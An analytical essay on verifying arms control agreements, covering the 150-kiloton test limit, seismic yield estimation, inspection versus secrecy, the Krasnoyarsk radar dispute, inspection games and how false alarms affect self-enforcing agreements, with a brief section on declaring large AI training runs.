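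According to the National Academies, the negotiators in 1974 wanted a quick agreement and chose a limit, 150 kilotons, high enough to avoid problems with verification. But weapons laboratories wanted to test close to the limit, and a bomb can explode with more force than its designers intended. The two governments therefore agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, although either side could ask for consultations about them. This allowance was sensible, but it gave a cheater an innocent explanation for a small excess.

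In January 1984, President Reagan told Congress that the Soviet Union had probably violated the limit. The Soviet government denied it, and several American scientists questioned the charge. Two months later, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, treated the violations as established in *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) and blamed them on the treaty's lack of verification guarantees.

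The argument was about how to estimate an explosion's yield from the waves it sends through the ground. Scientists compare the magnitude of those waves, recorded by seismographs, with the magnitudes from explosions of known yield. For the Americans, most of those explosions had been at their own test site in Nevada. Many seismologists believed that, because of the local geology, an explosion in Nevada produced weaker waves than an equally large one at the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk. If so, a conversion based on Nevada would overestimate the yields of Soviet tests.

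Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, a small difference in magnitude means a large difference in estimated yield. Suppose magnitude rises by 0.75 for every tenfold increase in yield, which is close to the relationship seismologists use. If Soviet tests registered 0.2 higher than American tests of the same size, estimates of Soviet yields would be too high by a factor of 10 to the power of 0.2/0.75, or about 1.85, and a lawful 150-kiloton test would be estimated at 277 kilotons.

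In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (1987), Evernden and Marsh concluded that American officials had made this mistake and that the claims of Soviet cheating were incorrect. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, found in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) that the pattern of estimated Soviet yields was consistent with a 150-kiloton limit. The accusation therefore looks like a false alarm, and it came from a systematic error that more measurements of the same kind would not have removed.

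To remedy this, the treaty required each country to give the other geological data about its test sites and the results of two explosions of known yield at each site. But the exchange was to take place when the treaty was ratified, and the Senate had not approved the treaty. The Reagan administration also doubted that the data would be enough.

Even with the right conversion, random error would remain. The next table applies the earlier detection rule to a single test, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. It uses illustrative error factors, where a factor of 2 means that 95 percent of estimates fall between half and twice the true yield.

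| Error factor | Estimates for a true yield of 150 kilotons | Estimate needed for a challenge | True yield detected 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75 to 300 | 268 | 422 |
| 1.5 | 100 to 225 | 211 | 275 |
| 1.3 | 115 to 195 | 187 | 222 |

So even with the smallest of these errors, inspectors who judged each test separately would often miss an excess of 50 kilotons. A country that regularly exceeded the limit would be easier to catch, because the yield estimates for its tests, taken together, would be too high.

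The Reagan administration wanted a more accurate method. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, describes the administration's interest in CORRTEX, which measures how fast the shock wave from an explosion crushes a cable buried nearby. The method requires the host country to announce the test and let foreigners place the cable beforehand. A partial limit makes such cooperation possible because the host still has lawful tests to announce. In 1990 the two countries agreed on new rules that allowed measurements at the test sites, and the treaty finally entered into force.

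It is less clear that the suspected violations would have been significant. Some supporters of a complete ban had complained that the 150-kiloton limit was too high to be meaningful. If they were right, a somewhat larger test would have taught Soviet weapon designers little that they could not learn from permitted tests. The United States could then have tolerated missing it, unless it took the legalistic view that even a minor breach showed bad faith.

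### Very small tests under a complete ban

*Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, a conference paper from the late 1980s, divides monitoring into three steps: detecting an event, identifying it as an explosion and estimating its yield. With a limit of 150 kilotons, the first two steps were easy and only the third was contentious. Under a complete ban, the third step is unnecessary because any nuclear explosion is a violation. Radioactive gas leaking from the ground would also prove a violation, whereas under a partial limit, a leak at a lawful test site shows only that a test took place.

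Smaller nuclear tests are harder to detect and identify because there are more ways to hide them and more earthquakes and industrial explosions of similar size. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that seismic networks could detect and identify explosions below 1 kiloton if nobody tried to conceal them, but it could not promise this if someone did. It concluded that under a complete ban there would always be some very low yield below which seismic methods could not detect and identify tests with high confidence.

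According to the National Academies chapter, about 100 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union were at least as strong as an explosion of somewhat less than 1 kiloton in hard rock, even after excluding those too deep or too far out at sea to be confused with a test. If scientists wrongly identified even 1 percent of these as explosions, they would raise a false alarm about once a year. A prohibition can therefore lead to false alarms even when nobody is doing anything that resembles the banned activity.

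Experts in the 1980s disagreed both about how small a test the United States could detect and about how small a test would matter.

| | Supporters of a complete ban | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Largest test that the Soviet Union could hide | About 1 kiloton | 10 to 20 kilotons in loose, dry ground, and up to 100 in a large cavity |
| Value of the tests it could hide | No real military significance | Useful for work on small weapons even below 1 kiloton, and for checking or developing larger ones at higher yields |

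Opponents mainly feared that the Soviet Union would test in a large underground cavity, which in theory can weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 100. Supporters replied that hiding a 100-kiloton test would take a cavity 150 metres across and 2 kilometres underground, and that digging one in hard rock would be unprecedented. Cavities in salt were more practical but had to be much smaller, and supporters said the suitable Soviet salt deposits lay in one area near the Caspian Sea, where a few extra seismic stations could monitor them.

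Supporters gave a similar answer about alluvium, which is loose, dry ground. They argued that the Soviet Union did not have deposits deep enough to hide tests above 1 kiloton, and that such tests tend to leave craters that satellites can photograph. Opponents also suggested that a country could hide a test by firing the bomb during a large earthquake. Supporters did not find this credible, because the country would have to keep the bomb ready for months or years and set it off within a minute or two of an unpredictable event.

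These replies cast doubt on the largest estimates of hidden tests, but they don't resolve the dispute, because opponents thought even tests below 1 kiloton were useful. If such small tests were useful, better seismographs might never be enough. *Seismic verification of underground explosions* goes further and calls a verifiable complete ban a contradiction. If supporters were right about both detection and significance, a complete ban would have passed the Nitze-Baker standard.

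The chance of catching a violator also depends on how many tests it needs. If inspectors have a 30 percent chance of detecting each test, and the chances are independent, they have an 83 percent chance of detecting at least one in a programme of five. Opponents accepted that developing a new weapon would usually take many tests. But the chances may not be independent, because a concealment method that works once may well work again.

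When the Carter administration negotiated a complete ban on nuclear tests in the late 1970s, the parties never defined which very small nuclear explosions would count as tests. Weapon designers can learn something from explosions equivalent to only a few pounds of ordinary explosive, and some fusion power research also uses tiny nuclear explosions. All of these experiments were far too small for the proposed monitoring system to detect.

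Inspectors could have detected smaller violations under the complete ban than under the limit. Supporters estimated that the largest test that could go undetected under the ban was about 1 kiloton. Even the opponents' estimate of 10 to 20 kilotons for loose ground was below the 72-kiloton excess in the most accurate row of the yield table. Only their estimate for large cavities was above it. But a 1-kiloton test would break a complete ban while no other country was testing, whereas the limit allowed every country to test at 150 kilotons. So the ban produces clearer evidence, as Finkelstein expected, but it also requires inspectors to catch smaller violations.

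In 1960 President Eisenhower proposed banning underground tests above a seismic magnitude of 4.75. This might have avoided two problems with enforcing a limit on yield. Inspectors could have compared the seismic signal directly with the limit, without estimating a yield, and a country that muffled its explosions to carry out larger tests would not have broken the rule. The United States and the Soviet Union were still negotiating over the proposal when the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane that May, and the talks made no further progress under Eisenhower.

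## What inspection gives away, and where to draw the line

Inspectors who can find a hidden weapon can usually also see things unrelated to the agreement, such as the layout of a base or the weaknesses of an army. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. They do not think fear of secret cheating fully explains the rarity, because a country can prove its compliance by giving its rival enough access. But the rival may use that access for something else.

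### A minimum and a maximum

Their model has two states. In each period, one can try to develop a new weapon, at a cost k and with a small chance λ of success. If it succeeds, the other state will have to offer it better terms in their disputes. The other state can respond by attacking, building up its own forces, or offering concessions that last as long as it sees no sign of a weapons programme.

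These concessions deter cheating only if the other state is likely enough to notice it. Let τ be the chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded, S the largest reward available for compliance, and G the value of the weapon to its owner, measured against the punishment for cheating. If we ignore the discounting of future payoffs, a deal can deter cheating when

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k.

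The left side is the reward the state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Cheating comes to light if the attempt succeeds or the other state detects it.

Suppose the chance of success is 10 percent, the attempt costs 2, the reward is worth 20 and the weapon is worth 100. The state then expects to gain 8 by cheating, and deterring it requires at least a one in three chance of detection. If the weapon is worth 200, the chance has to be at least 89 percent. Sometimes spies and satellites can detect cheating often enough that the parties don't need inspectors.

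If they do need inspectors, there is also a maximum level of inspection. The more the inspectors see, the more their own government could gain from an attack or a military build-up. Beyond some point, that government would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. The inspected state expects this and refuses to allow that much access. Suppose this happens once inspection gives a 50 percent chance of detection. Any chance of detection between a third and a half will then work for the first weapon, but no level will work for the second. In the full model, a more valuable weapon also lowers the maximum, because the inspected state gains more by expelling the inspectors and arming openly.

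If inspection gave nothing away, there would be no maximum, and in the model the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting the weapon. With perfect inspection, the other state would know as soon as cheating began and could respond just as it would have without an agreement, so it would lose nothing by trying one.

Coe and Vaynman also think that a state skilled in nuclear technology needs less monitoring if it may keep a hundred nuclear weapons than if it may have none, because secretly exceeding the limit changes the balance of power less than secretly breaking a ban. If the value of cheating in the example fell from 100 to 50, the minimum chance of detection needed would fall from 33 percent to about 6 percent. Ford made the same point about small violations near zero.

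But this comparison goes beyond their formal model, in which a state either arms or does not, and false alarms never occur. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their main result, although a higher rate would make deals harder to sustain. The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit showed that false alarms can be a serious problem when some of the activity is lawful. The model therefore includes an advantage of the higher limit but omits one of its main drawbacks.

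### Evidence from three arms races

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes completely. It had suspended them by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It nevertheless obstructed inspectors, and many American officials concluded that it was hiding weapons.

Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein was mainly protecting himself. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents on earlier inspection teams. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but inspectors who searched them could also learn how he was guarded. Almost all the obstructed visits were to such sites. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the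 danger inspections posed to the regime.

This is good evidence that inspection threatened the regime, but it is less clear that any level of inspection would have satisfied the United States. Coe and Vaynman point out that the Iraq Survey Group searched the country thoroughly after the 2003 invasion. But the group worked under an occupying army, so it is a poor model for inspections that a government could accept while remaining in power.

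The second case is the period between the world wars. The great powers agreed on limits for large warships in 1922 and 1930 without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could see it long before it was ready. Armies and air forces were harder to monitor because conscripts could quickly become soldiers and aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production. France wanted inspections. Britain opposed them, partly because they would reveal how small its stocks of war material were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France found out, it might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

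In 1951, the CIA warned in a report that more thorough inspection would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also reveal more American secrets.

The three arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This shows their importance, but not how often fear of inspection prevented an agreement. It is also hard to measure how much an inspection would give away. Krass (1996) reports in *The Costs, Risks, and Benefits of Arms Control* that the Office of Technology Assessment found it difficult to weigh the secrets a country gains through inspections against those it loses. Krass doubts that anyone could quantify the comparison.

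Historians therefore have to rely heavily on what officials said, and officials did not always mean it. According to the appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse and take the blame. A government that dislikes an agreement for other reasons can also use fear of espionage as an excuse to reject it. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* adds that verification matters only once both sides are open to a deal.

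### Technologies with civilian uses

How much inspectors need to see, and how much else they learn, also depends on the technology. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article on monitoring AI, draws on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe about two relevant properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a military use from a civilian one. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and a close look reveals more about activities outside the limit when integration is high.

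| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: several agreements, the earliest without inspectors | Warships between the wars: limits monitored by spies |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear material: civilian production allowed under intrusive inspection | Anti-satellite weapons: no agreement |

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. But nuclear plants are fairly isolated from the rest of a country's industry and armed forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that inspectors might steal secrets from their civilian nuclear industry, but they also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

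Anti-satellite weapons are hard to tell apart from civilian spacecraft, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban in the late 1970s, the Soviets wanted it to cover the Space Shuttle, which the Americans considered a civilian vehicle. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might disclose too much about other American space systems. Banning the weapons would not have solved either problem, because spacecraft that could also disable satellites would have remained legal.

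These categories influence negotiations but do not determine their outcome. Biotechnology is widely used, and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Governments still agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972, but the treaty has no standing system for international verification. Daley notes that disputes over trade secrets, defensive research and export controls also helped prevent one.

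### Whether a limit needs more intrusive inspection than a ban

Inspection could plausibly give away more under a partial limit than under near-total disarmament. If a country may keep part of a weapons programme, inspectors have to examine that part and may learn about weapons the country would use in a future war. As Wiesner noted, countries that have largely disarmed have fewer secrets to protect.

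A broad enough ban can also make inspectors unnecessary. Coe and Vaynman suggest that the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles between the wars, including civilian ones. Any lorry a spy saw would then have been a violation, whether or not it belonged to an army. But the ban would have deprived the civilian economy of lorries, which probably explains why nobody adopted it.

Most of the historical cases suggest the opposite, however. Iraq was under a prohibition, and inspectors needed access to palaces because they had to rule out weapons in places where Iraq had declared none. The naval treaties were partial limits and needed no inspectors. Small excesses in a ship's tonnage could escape notice, but the British Admiralty thought large ones would be easy to detect.

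Two total bans can also need very different amounts of inspection. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Production is slow and takes place in a few large plants, but a country could assemble weapons quickly at many military bases and disguise some of the work as tests of ordinary explosives. The second ban would therefore require much more intrusive inspections.

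Enforcing a partial limit takes more intrusive inspection when lawful and unlawful weapons look alike and come from the same factory. It may take very little intrusion when the weapons are large, slow to build and easy to count from outside.

### Limiting what others can see

Negotiators can also reduce the need for inspection by banning only a visible part of an activity. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, for example, left underground nuclear tests legal. Earlier that year, the United States and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a complete ban. Because seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year, but Khrushchev offered only three. The Soviet government saw compulsory inspections as an opportunity for espionage.

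Daley points out that neither number came from seismology. Each reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept. The two governments also disagreed about procedures and wording. They no longer had to agree on a number once they left underground tests legal.

The SALT I agreement of 1972 counted launchers, such as silos, because American satellites could reliably detect them but could not detect the missiles. In 1964 the United States had proposed freezing the number of missiles, with inspections to verify the freeze. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept such inspections of their own factories. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later agreement to better satellites.

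But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of satellites, because the missiles had changed too. In the early 1960s, Soviet military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By 1971 many of the military missiles were in silos, and American intelligence could tell the two programmes apart. The freeze would also have preserved an American lead in numbers, which gave the Soviet Union another reason to reject it.

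Counting launchers made SALT easier to verify but limited nuclear forces imprecisely, because a silo can hold a missile with one warhead or several. This is partly why the total number of nuclear weapons could rise even though SALT II limited launchers.

The INF Treaty went further and eliminated a whole class of missiles, but its inspectors still had to deal with missiles that were still legal. The Soviet Union made the banned SS-20 in the same plant as the SS-25, a longer-range missile it could keep. The two looked alike from the outside, and their first stages were identical.

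In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time. American officials later realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right to visit American plants, where they might learn about stealth technology and radar. Some officials called the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have allowed the Soviets to inspect a cereal factory. The CIA recommended no inspections at all.

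The final treaty allowed each side to monitor the exits of one missile factory. At the Soviet plant, an X-ray scanner measured a missile's second stage through its container. The measurement could distinguish an SS-20 from an SS-25 without revealing the SS-25's design. American officials knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations but considered the risk acceptable.

Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about secrecy. In 1986, when the Politburo discussed inspections of Soviet forces in Europe, the chief of the general staff objected that foreigners would "see all that shame", meaning the poor state of the troops. The political leaders overruled him. They had come to believe that the military was mostly trying to hide its own failings.

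This political change may have mattered as much as the scanner. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement*, which counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, argues that political upheaval in a hostile country can make an agreement more likely. Its rivals become less certain that it will cheat, so they may take a chance on cooperation if they can monitor the country closely. If so, inspections that both sides can accept may be necessary for an agreement but not the cause of it.

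All these agreements left states free to compete in ways the agreements didn't cover. Nuclear testing continued underground, and between the wars the great powers spent less on large warships but kept building other weapons. Drawing the line where violations are visible can make an agreement easier to enforce, partly because the agreement then restrains less.

### Zero as a line to agree on

Schelling argued that zero is a focal point for limits on gas, a line that enemies who can't negotiate can each expect the other to recognise. Governments with years to talk need a focal point less, and can agree on limits such as 1,550 warheads or 150 kilotons. They can also choose a conspicuous line short of a total ban, as they did in 1963 when they banned all nuclear tests except those underground.

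Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, survey restrictions on weapons from the crossbow to cluster munitions and support part of Schelling's argument. They find that clear, simple rules work better, such as the bans on gas and permanently blinding lasers. By contrast, limits on submarine warfare and the bombing of cities broke down in the early 20th century because armed forces found them impractical to follow in war.

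But clarity is only one factor they identify. They think a weapon's military value most influences whether states want to restrict it, and note that most successful bans cover weapons that are not especially effective. Some prohibitions may therefore hold because the parties give up little, as in the shallow treaties that Downs and colleagues described.

Scharre and Lamberth also define success as restraint, even if it is temporary or some states violate it. Many of the rules they survey concern the use of weapons in war, which is hard to hide from the enemy, as with gas. The record of these rules is weak evidence on whether prohibitions are easier to enforce against a secret stockpile. Scharre and Lamberth think formal verification may be necessary for weapons that states can develop secretly, such as chemical and nuclear weapons.

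### Warning without a cap

If governments cannot agree on a cap, they might still agree to tell each other what they are doing. Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China would each declare in advance any AI training run above a set amount of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model). The agreement would prohibit undeclared runs above that threshold, but a declared and monitored run could be as large as its developer wanted.

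A joint technical body would compare records of chip use with inventories of chips, and could ask for access if the two did not match. Daley thinks the two countries might accept this more readily than a cap on AI capabilities because both could continue development and neither would have to fear being surprised by the other's progress. A country caught by surprise might have to launch an expensive emergency programme.

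The proposal works only if neither country expects a small, temporary lead to become permanent. A country that was behind would welcome warning of its rival's progress, but a country that was ahead and expected a decisive advantage would have little reason to provide it. Daley assumes, without claiming to show, that the two countries share enough of an interest in avoiding surprise.

The trade-off between detection and secrecy remains even without a cap. The same data centre may serve commercial customers, scientists, intelligence agencies and the military. To check a declaration, monitors might need to know how many chips the centre has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. A rival could use that information to estimate how quickly the country could expand its computing power in a crisis.

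Better AI tools could help monitors detect undeclared runs, but they can also make agreement harder, because they could extract more secrets from the same data, including data collected years earlier. A country that fears this will provide less data, which leaves its rival more uncertain about compliance and more likely to demand further access.

As a remedy, Daley proposes monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from other information and let the inspected country check what those systems collected and disclosed. The INF scanner did something similar for a missile in a container. Whether this would work for large AI data centres against a hostile state is, in Daley's view, conjecture.

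The warning also has to come early enough to be useful. If monitors discover a prohibited run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the other country can no longer stop the violation.

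## Punishing on doubtful evidence

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in his January 1961 article "After Detection—What?" that a government may accept a high risk of detection if it expects to discourage, evade or absorb the response. He had made the same case in a 1960 RAND Corporation memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*.

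Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, reports that Iklé expected little from world opinion because people soon forget violations. Iklé thought the injured country might also hesitate to respond if doing so endangered policies it cared about more. It could restore the military situation that existed before the agreement, but this would do little to deter a cheater, which would gain if nobody noticed the violation and be back where it started if somebody did. Iklé wanted the injured country to go further and threaten a build-up that would leave the cheater worse off, although carrying out this punishment would require the injured country to spend more on its military and risk a faster arms race.

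Iklé's objection to mere restoration depends on what the cheater thinks of the agreement. A country that values mutual restraint loses when the agreement ends, because it falls from C to R, but one that signed only to gain an advantage loses nothing it wanted.

### A radar nobody could hide

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, because large radars were the part of a nationwide missile defence that took longest to build. In the summer of 1983, the United States found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border. One of its two main buildings was about 80 metres tall, according to *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe,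 2018).

The treaty also permitted large radars for tracking objects in space, and Soviet officials said this was one. They could offer that excuse only because the treaty was a partial limit. The excuse was poor because the radar faced the horizon and could not detect what passed overhead, and even critics of the Reagan administration rejected it. But the critics also doubted that the radar mattered much. Pentagon officials thought it could help direct a missile defence, but members of Congress who visited the site in 1987 thought it unsuitable for that and argued that an unfinished radar did not yet violate the treaty.

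Soviet leaders spent several years looking for a compromise. They offered to stop building if the United States stopped work on its radars in Greenland and England, then to remove the equipment but leave the buildings, and finally to turn the site into an international space centre. The United States insisted that they dismantle the site. In September 1989, six years after the discovery, Mikhail Gorbachev agreed without conditions, and a month later his foreign minister admitted that the site was a "clear violation".

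The United States did little to punish the violation during those six years. In 1986 President Reagan responded to Soviet violations in general by speeding up a cruise missile programme and abandoning his policy of observing the unratified SALT II treaty, but he ordered nothing specific to the radar. In March 1987 he told Congress that new agreements required compliance with the old ones, but nine months later he signed the INF Treaty with the radar dispute still unresolved.

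Former Soviet officials say their government had expected the Americans to find the radar quickly and treat the violation as a technicality. Building at a lawful site in the far north would have cost much more because of the permafrost. If the officials are right, near-certain detection failed to deter the violation because Soviet leaders expected no serious response, as Iklé had feared.

Koch and colleagues attribute the eventual success to American persistence and Gorbachev's wish for better relations with the West. It is hard to tell how much persistence would have achieved without Gorbachev. Keith Payne, in his foreword to Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026), complains that Washington usually avoids acting on violations to protect negotiations. Krasnoyarsk only partly fits this complaint, because the United States named the violation year after year while it kept negotiating.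 The United States would have given up a lot by refusing to sign the INF Treaty to punish the Soviet Union for one unfinished radar.

Krasnoyarsk was also a dispute between two superpowers, each with a strong interest in the other's behaviour. Roberts points out that in treaties with many members, a violation may threaten only a few of them. Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, as did East Asian governments in Iraq's. Members also have to believe the accuser. In the 1980s the Reagan administration failed to convince many allies that the Soviet Union was using chemical and biological weapons in Asia, which made them more sceptical of later American evidence.

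A great power is especially hard to punish. Perkovich and Acton (*Enforcement and the Relative Silence on Verification*, 2010) consider a world without nuclear weapons in which the United States or Russia breaks the ban. Smaller countries would hesitate to impose sanctions, and those that had given up their own weapons would need some other reliable way to deter or defeat the violator. Under a partial limit, countries keep more of their own means to respond. Perkovich and Acton conclude that enforcement is a harder problem than verification, and that even perfect verification would not solve it.

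### Why inspectors and cheats both take chances

Inspectors rarely get clear evidence, because they usually cannot look everywhere and what they find may mislead them. Game theorists have studied this problem since the early 1960s, when the American arms control agency commissioned work on it. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys the results and treats inspection as a statistical test in which one side chooses its behaviour strategically.

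Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, explains the basic idea with ticket checks on public transport in Munich. If inspectors checked every passenger, everyone would buy a ticket and the checks would be a waste of money. If inspectors then stopped checking, nobody would buy a ticket, and checking would pay again. The only stable outcome is for both sides to act unpredictably, with inspectors checking some passengers and some passengers travelling without a ticket.

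Suppose a ticket costs €3, the fine is €60 and each check costs €1.50. Paying and cheating cost a passenger the same on average when the chance of a check is 3/60, or 5 percent. Fines just cover the cost of checks when 1.50/60, or 2.5 percent, of passengers cheat, so at that rate the transport company does equally well by checking or not. These two rates form the equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone.

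The cheating rate depends on the cost of inspection and the fine, not on the ticket price. If the ticket price doubled to €6, the company would check 10 percent of passengers, but 2.5 percent would still cheat. Greater temptation leads to more inspection, provided the inspectors can afford it. If the fine doubled instead, the inspection and cheating rates would both halve.

Arms control inspectors don't collect fines, so Avenhaus assumes instead that they lose something when a state cheats, and lose less if they catch it. If inspections were free and never raised false alarms, the inspectors would always inspect, and the state would comply whenever the chance of detection was high enough. A state that gains 2 from an undetected violation and loses 8 from a detected one would comply if that chance were above 2/(2 + 8), or 20 percent.

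False alarms make inspection costly again. If the inspectors were sure that the state complied, an inspection could only produce a false accusation, so they would prefer not to inspect. The state would then be tempted to cheat. In the resulting equilibrium, the odds that the state cheats are

(cost of a false alarm × false-alarm rate) / (value of catching a violation × detection rate).

Suppose inspectors lose 1 from a false alarm and gain 5 from catching a violation. In the earlier example, where the state exceeds a limit of 100 by 10 units, the false-alarm rate is 5 percent and the detection rate is 26 percent. At those rates, the state cheats 3.7 percent of the time. If inspectors detected 90 percent of violations, it would cheat 1.1 percent of the time. Clearer evidence, which a prohibition often provides, therefore reduces cheating partly by making inspectors more willing to look.

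The inspectors can do better still by committing in advance. If the Munich company announced that it would check slightly more than 5 percent of passengers and everyone believed it, nobody would gain by cheating. The company would then be tempted to save money by checking fewer, so its promise has to be binding. Avenhaus finds that arms control inspectors can likewise get full compliance if they always inspect and credibly announce a standard of evidence that makes cheating unprofitable. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends the problem to a fixed number of inspections spread over many periods. In its model, an inspector who commits to a random schedule gets lawful behaviour for as long as inspections remain.

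A treaty that fixes how often inspections take place should deter violations better than one that leaves each inspection to a political decision. But it is easier for a treaty to fix a schedule of inspections than to force a government to act on what the inspectors find.

Adding inspections can also do harm. Avenhaus considers a plant that inspectors examine thoroughly at the end of each year, when they are certain to discover any violation. Extra visits during the year could reveal a violation sooner, but might also raise false alarms. If the penalty for cheating is larger than the gain from cheating for a whole year, the state will comply without the extra visits, which would only harm both sides.

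Some officials have objected that this kind of analysis insults states by assuming they might break treaties they have ratified. Avenhaus answers that showing that compliance is a state's best choice requires working out what the state would get by cheating. *Inspector Leadership*, a book chapter on the same models, acknowledges that in practice the inspected party obeys the rules in the vast majority of cases.

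### When one alarm ends the agreement

In most agreements the parties can cheat many times, and the main penalty is the loss of future cooperation. Suppose two parties each get C = 3 per period from mutual compliance and R = 1 from an open race, and a party that cheats alone gets T = 5. An alarm sounds with probability p if a party cheats, and a false alarm sounds with probability a if nobody does. After a single alarm, both sides race permanently. Each party values a payoff in the next period at d times the same payoff now.

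Let W be the value of the agreement to one party, over and above the open race. In the current period compliance adds C − R. The agreement then survives to the next period with probability 1 − a, and will again be worth W. This gives

W = (C − R) + d(1 − a)W, or W = (C − R)/(1 − d + da).

With d = 0.9 and a = 0.05, W is 2/0.145, or 13.8, compared with 20 if there were no false alarms. A 5 percent false-alarm rate therefore reduces the agreement's value by almost a third, even if nobody ever cheats.

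A party that cheats for one period gains T − C straight away. But it also reduces the agreement's chance of survival by p − a, at a cost of d(p − a)W. It therefore complies if the cost is at least as large as the gain, which means that

p ≥ a + (T − C)(1 − d + da)/(d(C − R)).

With these figures, p must be at least 0.05 + 0.161, or about 21 percent. A party that has no reason to cheat once has no reason to cheat repeatedly, because it faces the same choice in every period.

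| False-alarm rate per period | Average life of an honest agreement | Detection rate needed for compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No end | 11% |
| 1% | 100 periods | 13% |
| 5% | 20 periods | 21% |
| 10% | 10 periods | 31% |
| 20% | 5 periods | 51% |

Each extra percentage point of false alarms raises the required detection rate by two points here. One point makes up for alarms that would have sounded even without cheating. The other is needed because false alarms shorten the agreement and make it worth less, so a party has less to lose by cheating. If d falls to 0.7, because the parties care less about the future or expect the agreement to collapse for other reasons, the required rate at 5 percent false alarms rises to 53 percent, and at 0.5 even certain detection is not enough.

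Inspectors can protect an agreement that both sides value even if they miss about three violations out of four. For example, a 26 percent chance of noticing an excess of 10 units is enough to deter it if the extra units are worth 2 to the country.

But a stricter standard of proof can undo this. When the inspectors allowed a false-alarm rate of only 1 percent, their chance of noticing the 10 units fell to 9 percent, below the 13 percent that the table shows is needed to deter the violation. The best compromise is a false-alarm rate of about 2.2 percent, the lowest that still does so. At that rate, an honest agreement lasts about 45 periods on average and is worth 16.7 to each side.

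Under a prohibition with a measurement error of only 1 unit, the inspectors hardly face a trade-off. They could ignore every estimate below 5 units and still almost certainly notice a programme of 10, with a false alarm about once in three million periods. This is a strong argument for prohibitions if a violation has to be large to be worthwhile. But if 1 unit under the prohibition is worth as much as 10 units above the limit, as it might be near zero, the inspectors face the same trade-off under both rules.

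The calculation applies only if an agreement can survive a successful violation. If one undetected violation would decide the contest for good, as some people fear with advanced AI, threatening to end cooperation later would not deter anyone.

### Punishing for a while

Permanently ending cooperation is a harsh response to evidence that may be wrong. Economists encountered this problem when studying cartels, groups of firms that agree to restrict output and keep prices high. Cartel agreements are usually illegal, so members cannot go to court when one of them cheats, and the agreement has to be self-enforcing.

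*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel in which each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce. A low price may mean that a firm has overproduced, or only that customers bought less than usual. The firms therefore set a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all compete for a fixed number of periods as they would without a cartel, and then return to restricting output.

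The same remedy works in the two-party example. Suppose that after an alarm, both sides race openly for N periods and then comply again. The table shows the shortest punishment that deters cheating, with the false-alarm rate still at 5 percent.

| Detection rate per period | Shortest punishment | Share of the time that honest parties cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 21.1% | Permanent | None in the long run |
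| 25% | 13 periods | 61% |
| 30% | 8 periods | 71% |
| 50% | 4 periods | 83% |
| 90% | 2 periods | 91% |

Better evidence allows milder punishment, which keeps the agreement in force for more of the time when both sides are complying. With a detection rate of 50 percent, the agreement is worth 17.3 to each side if a punishment lasts four periods and 13.8 if it is permanent.

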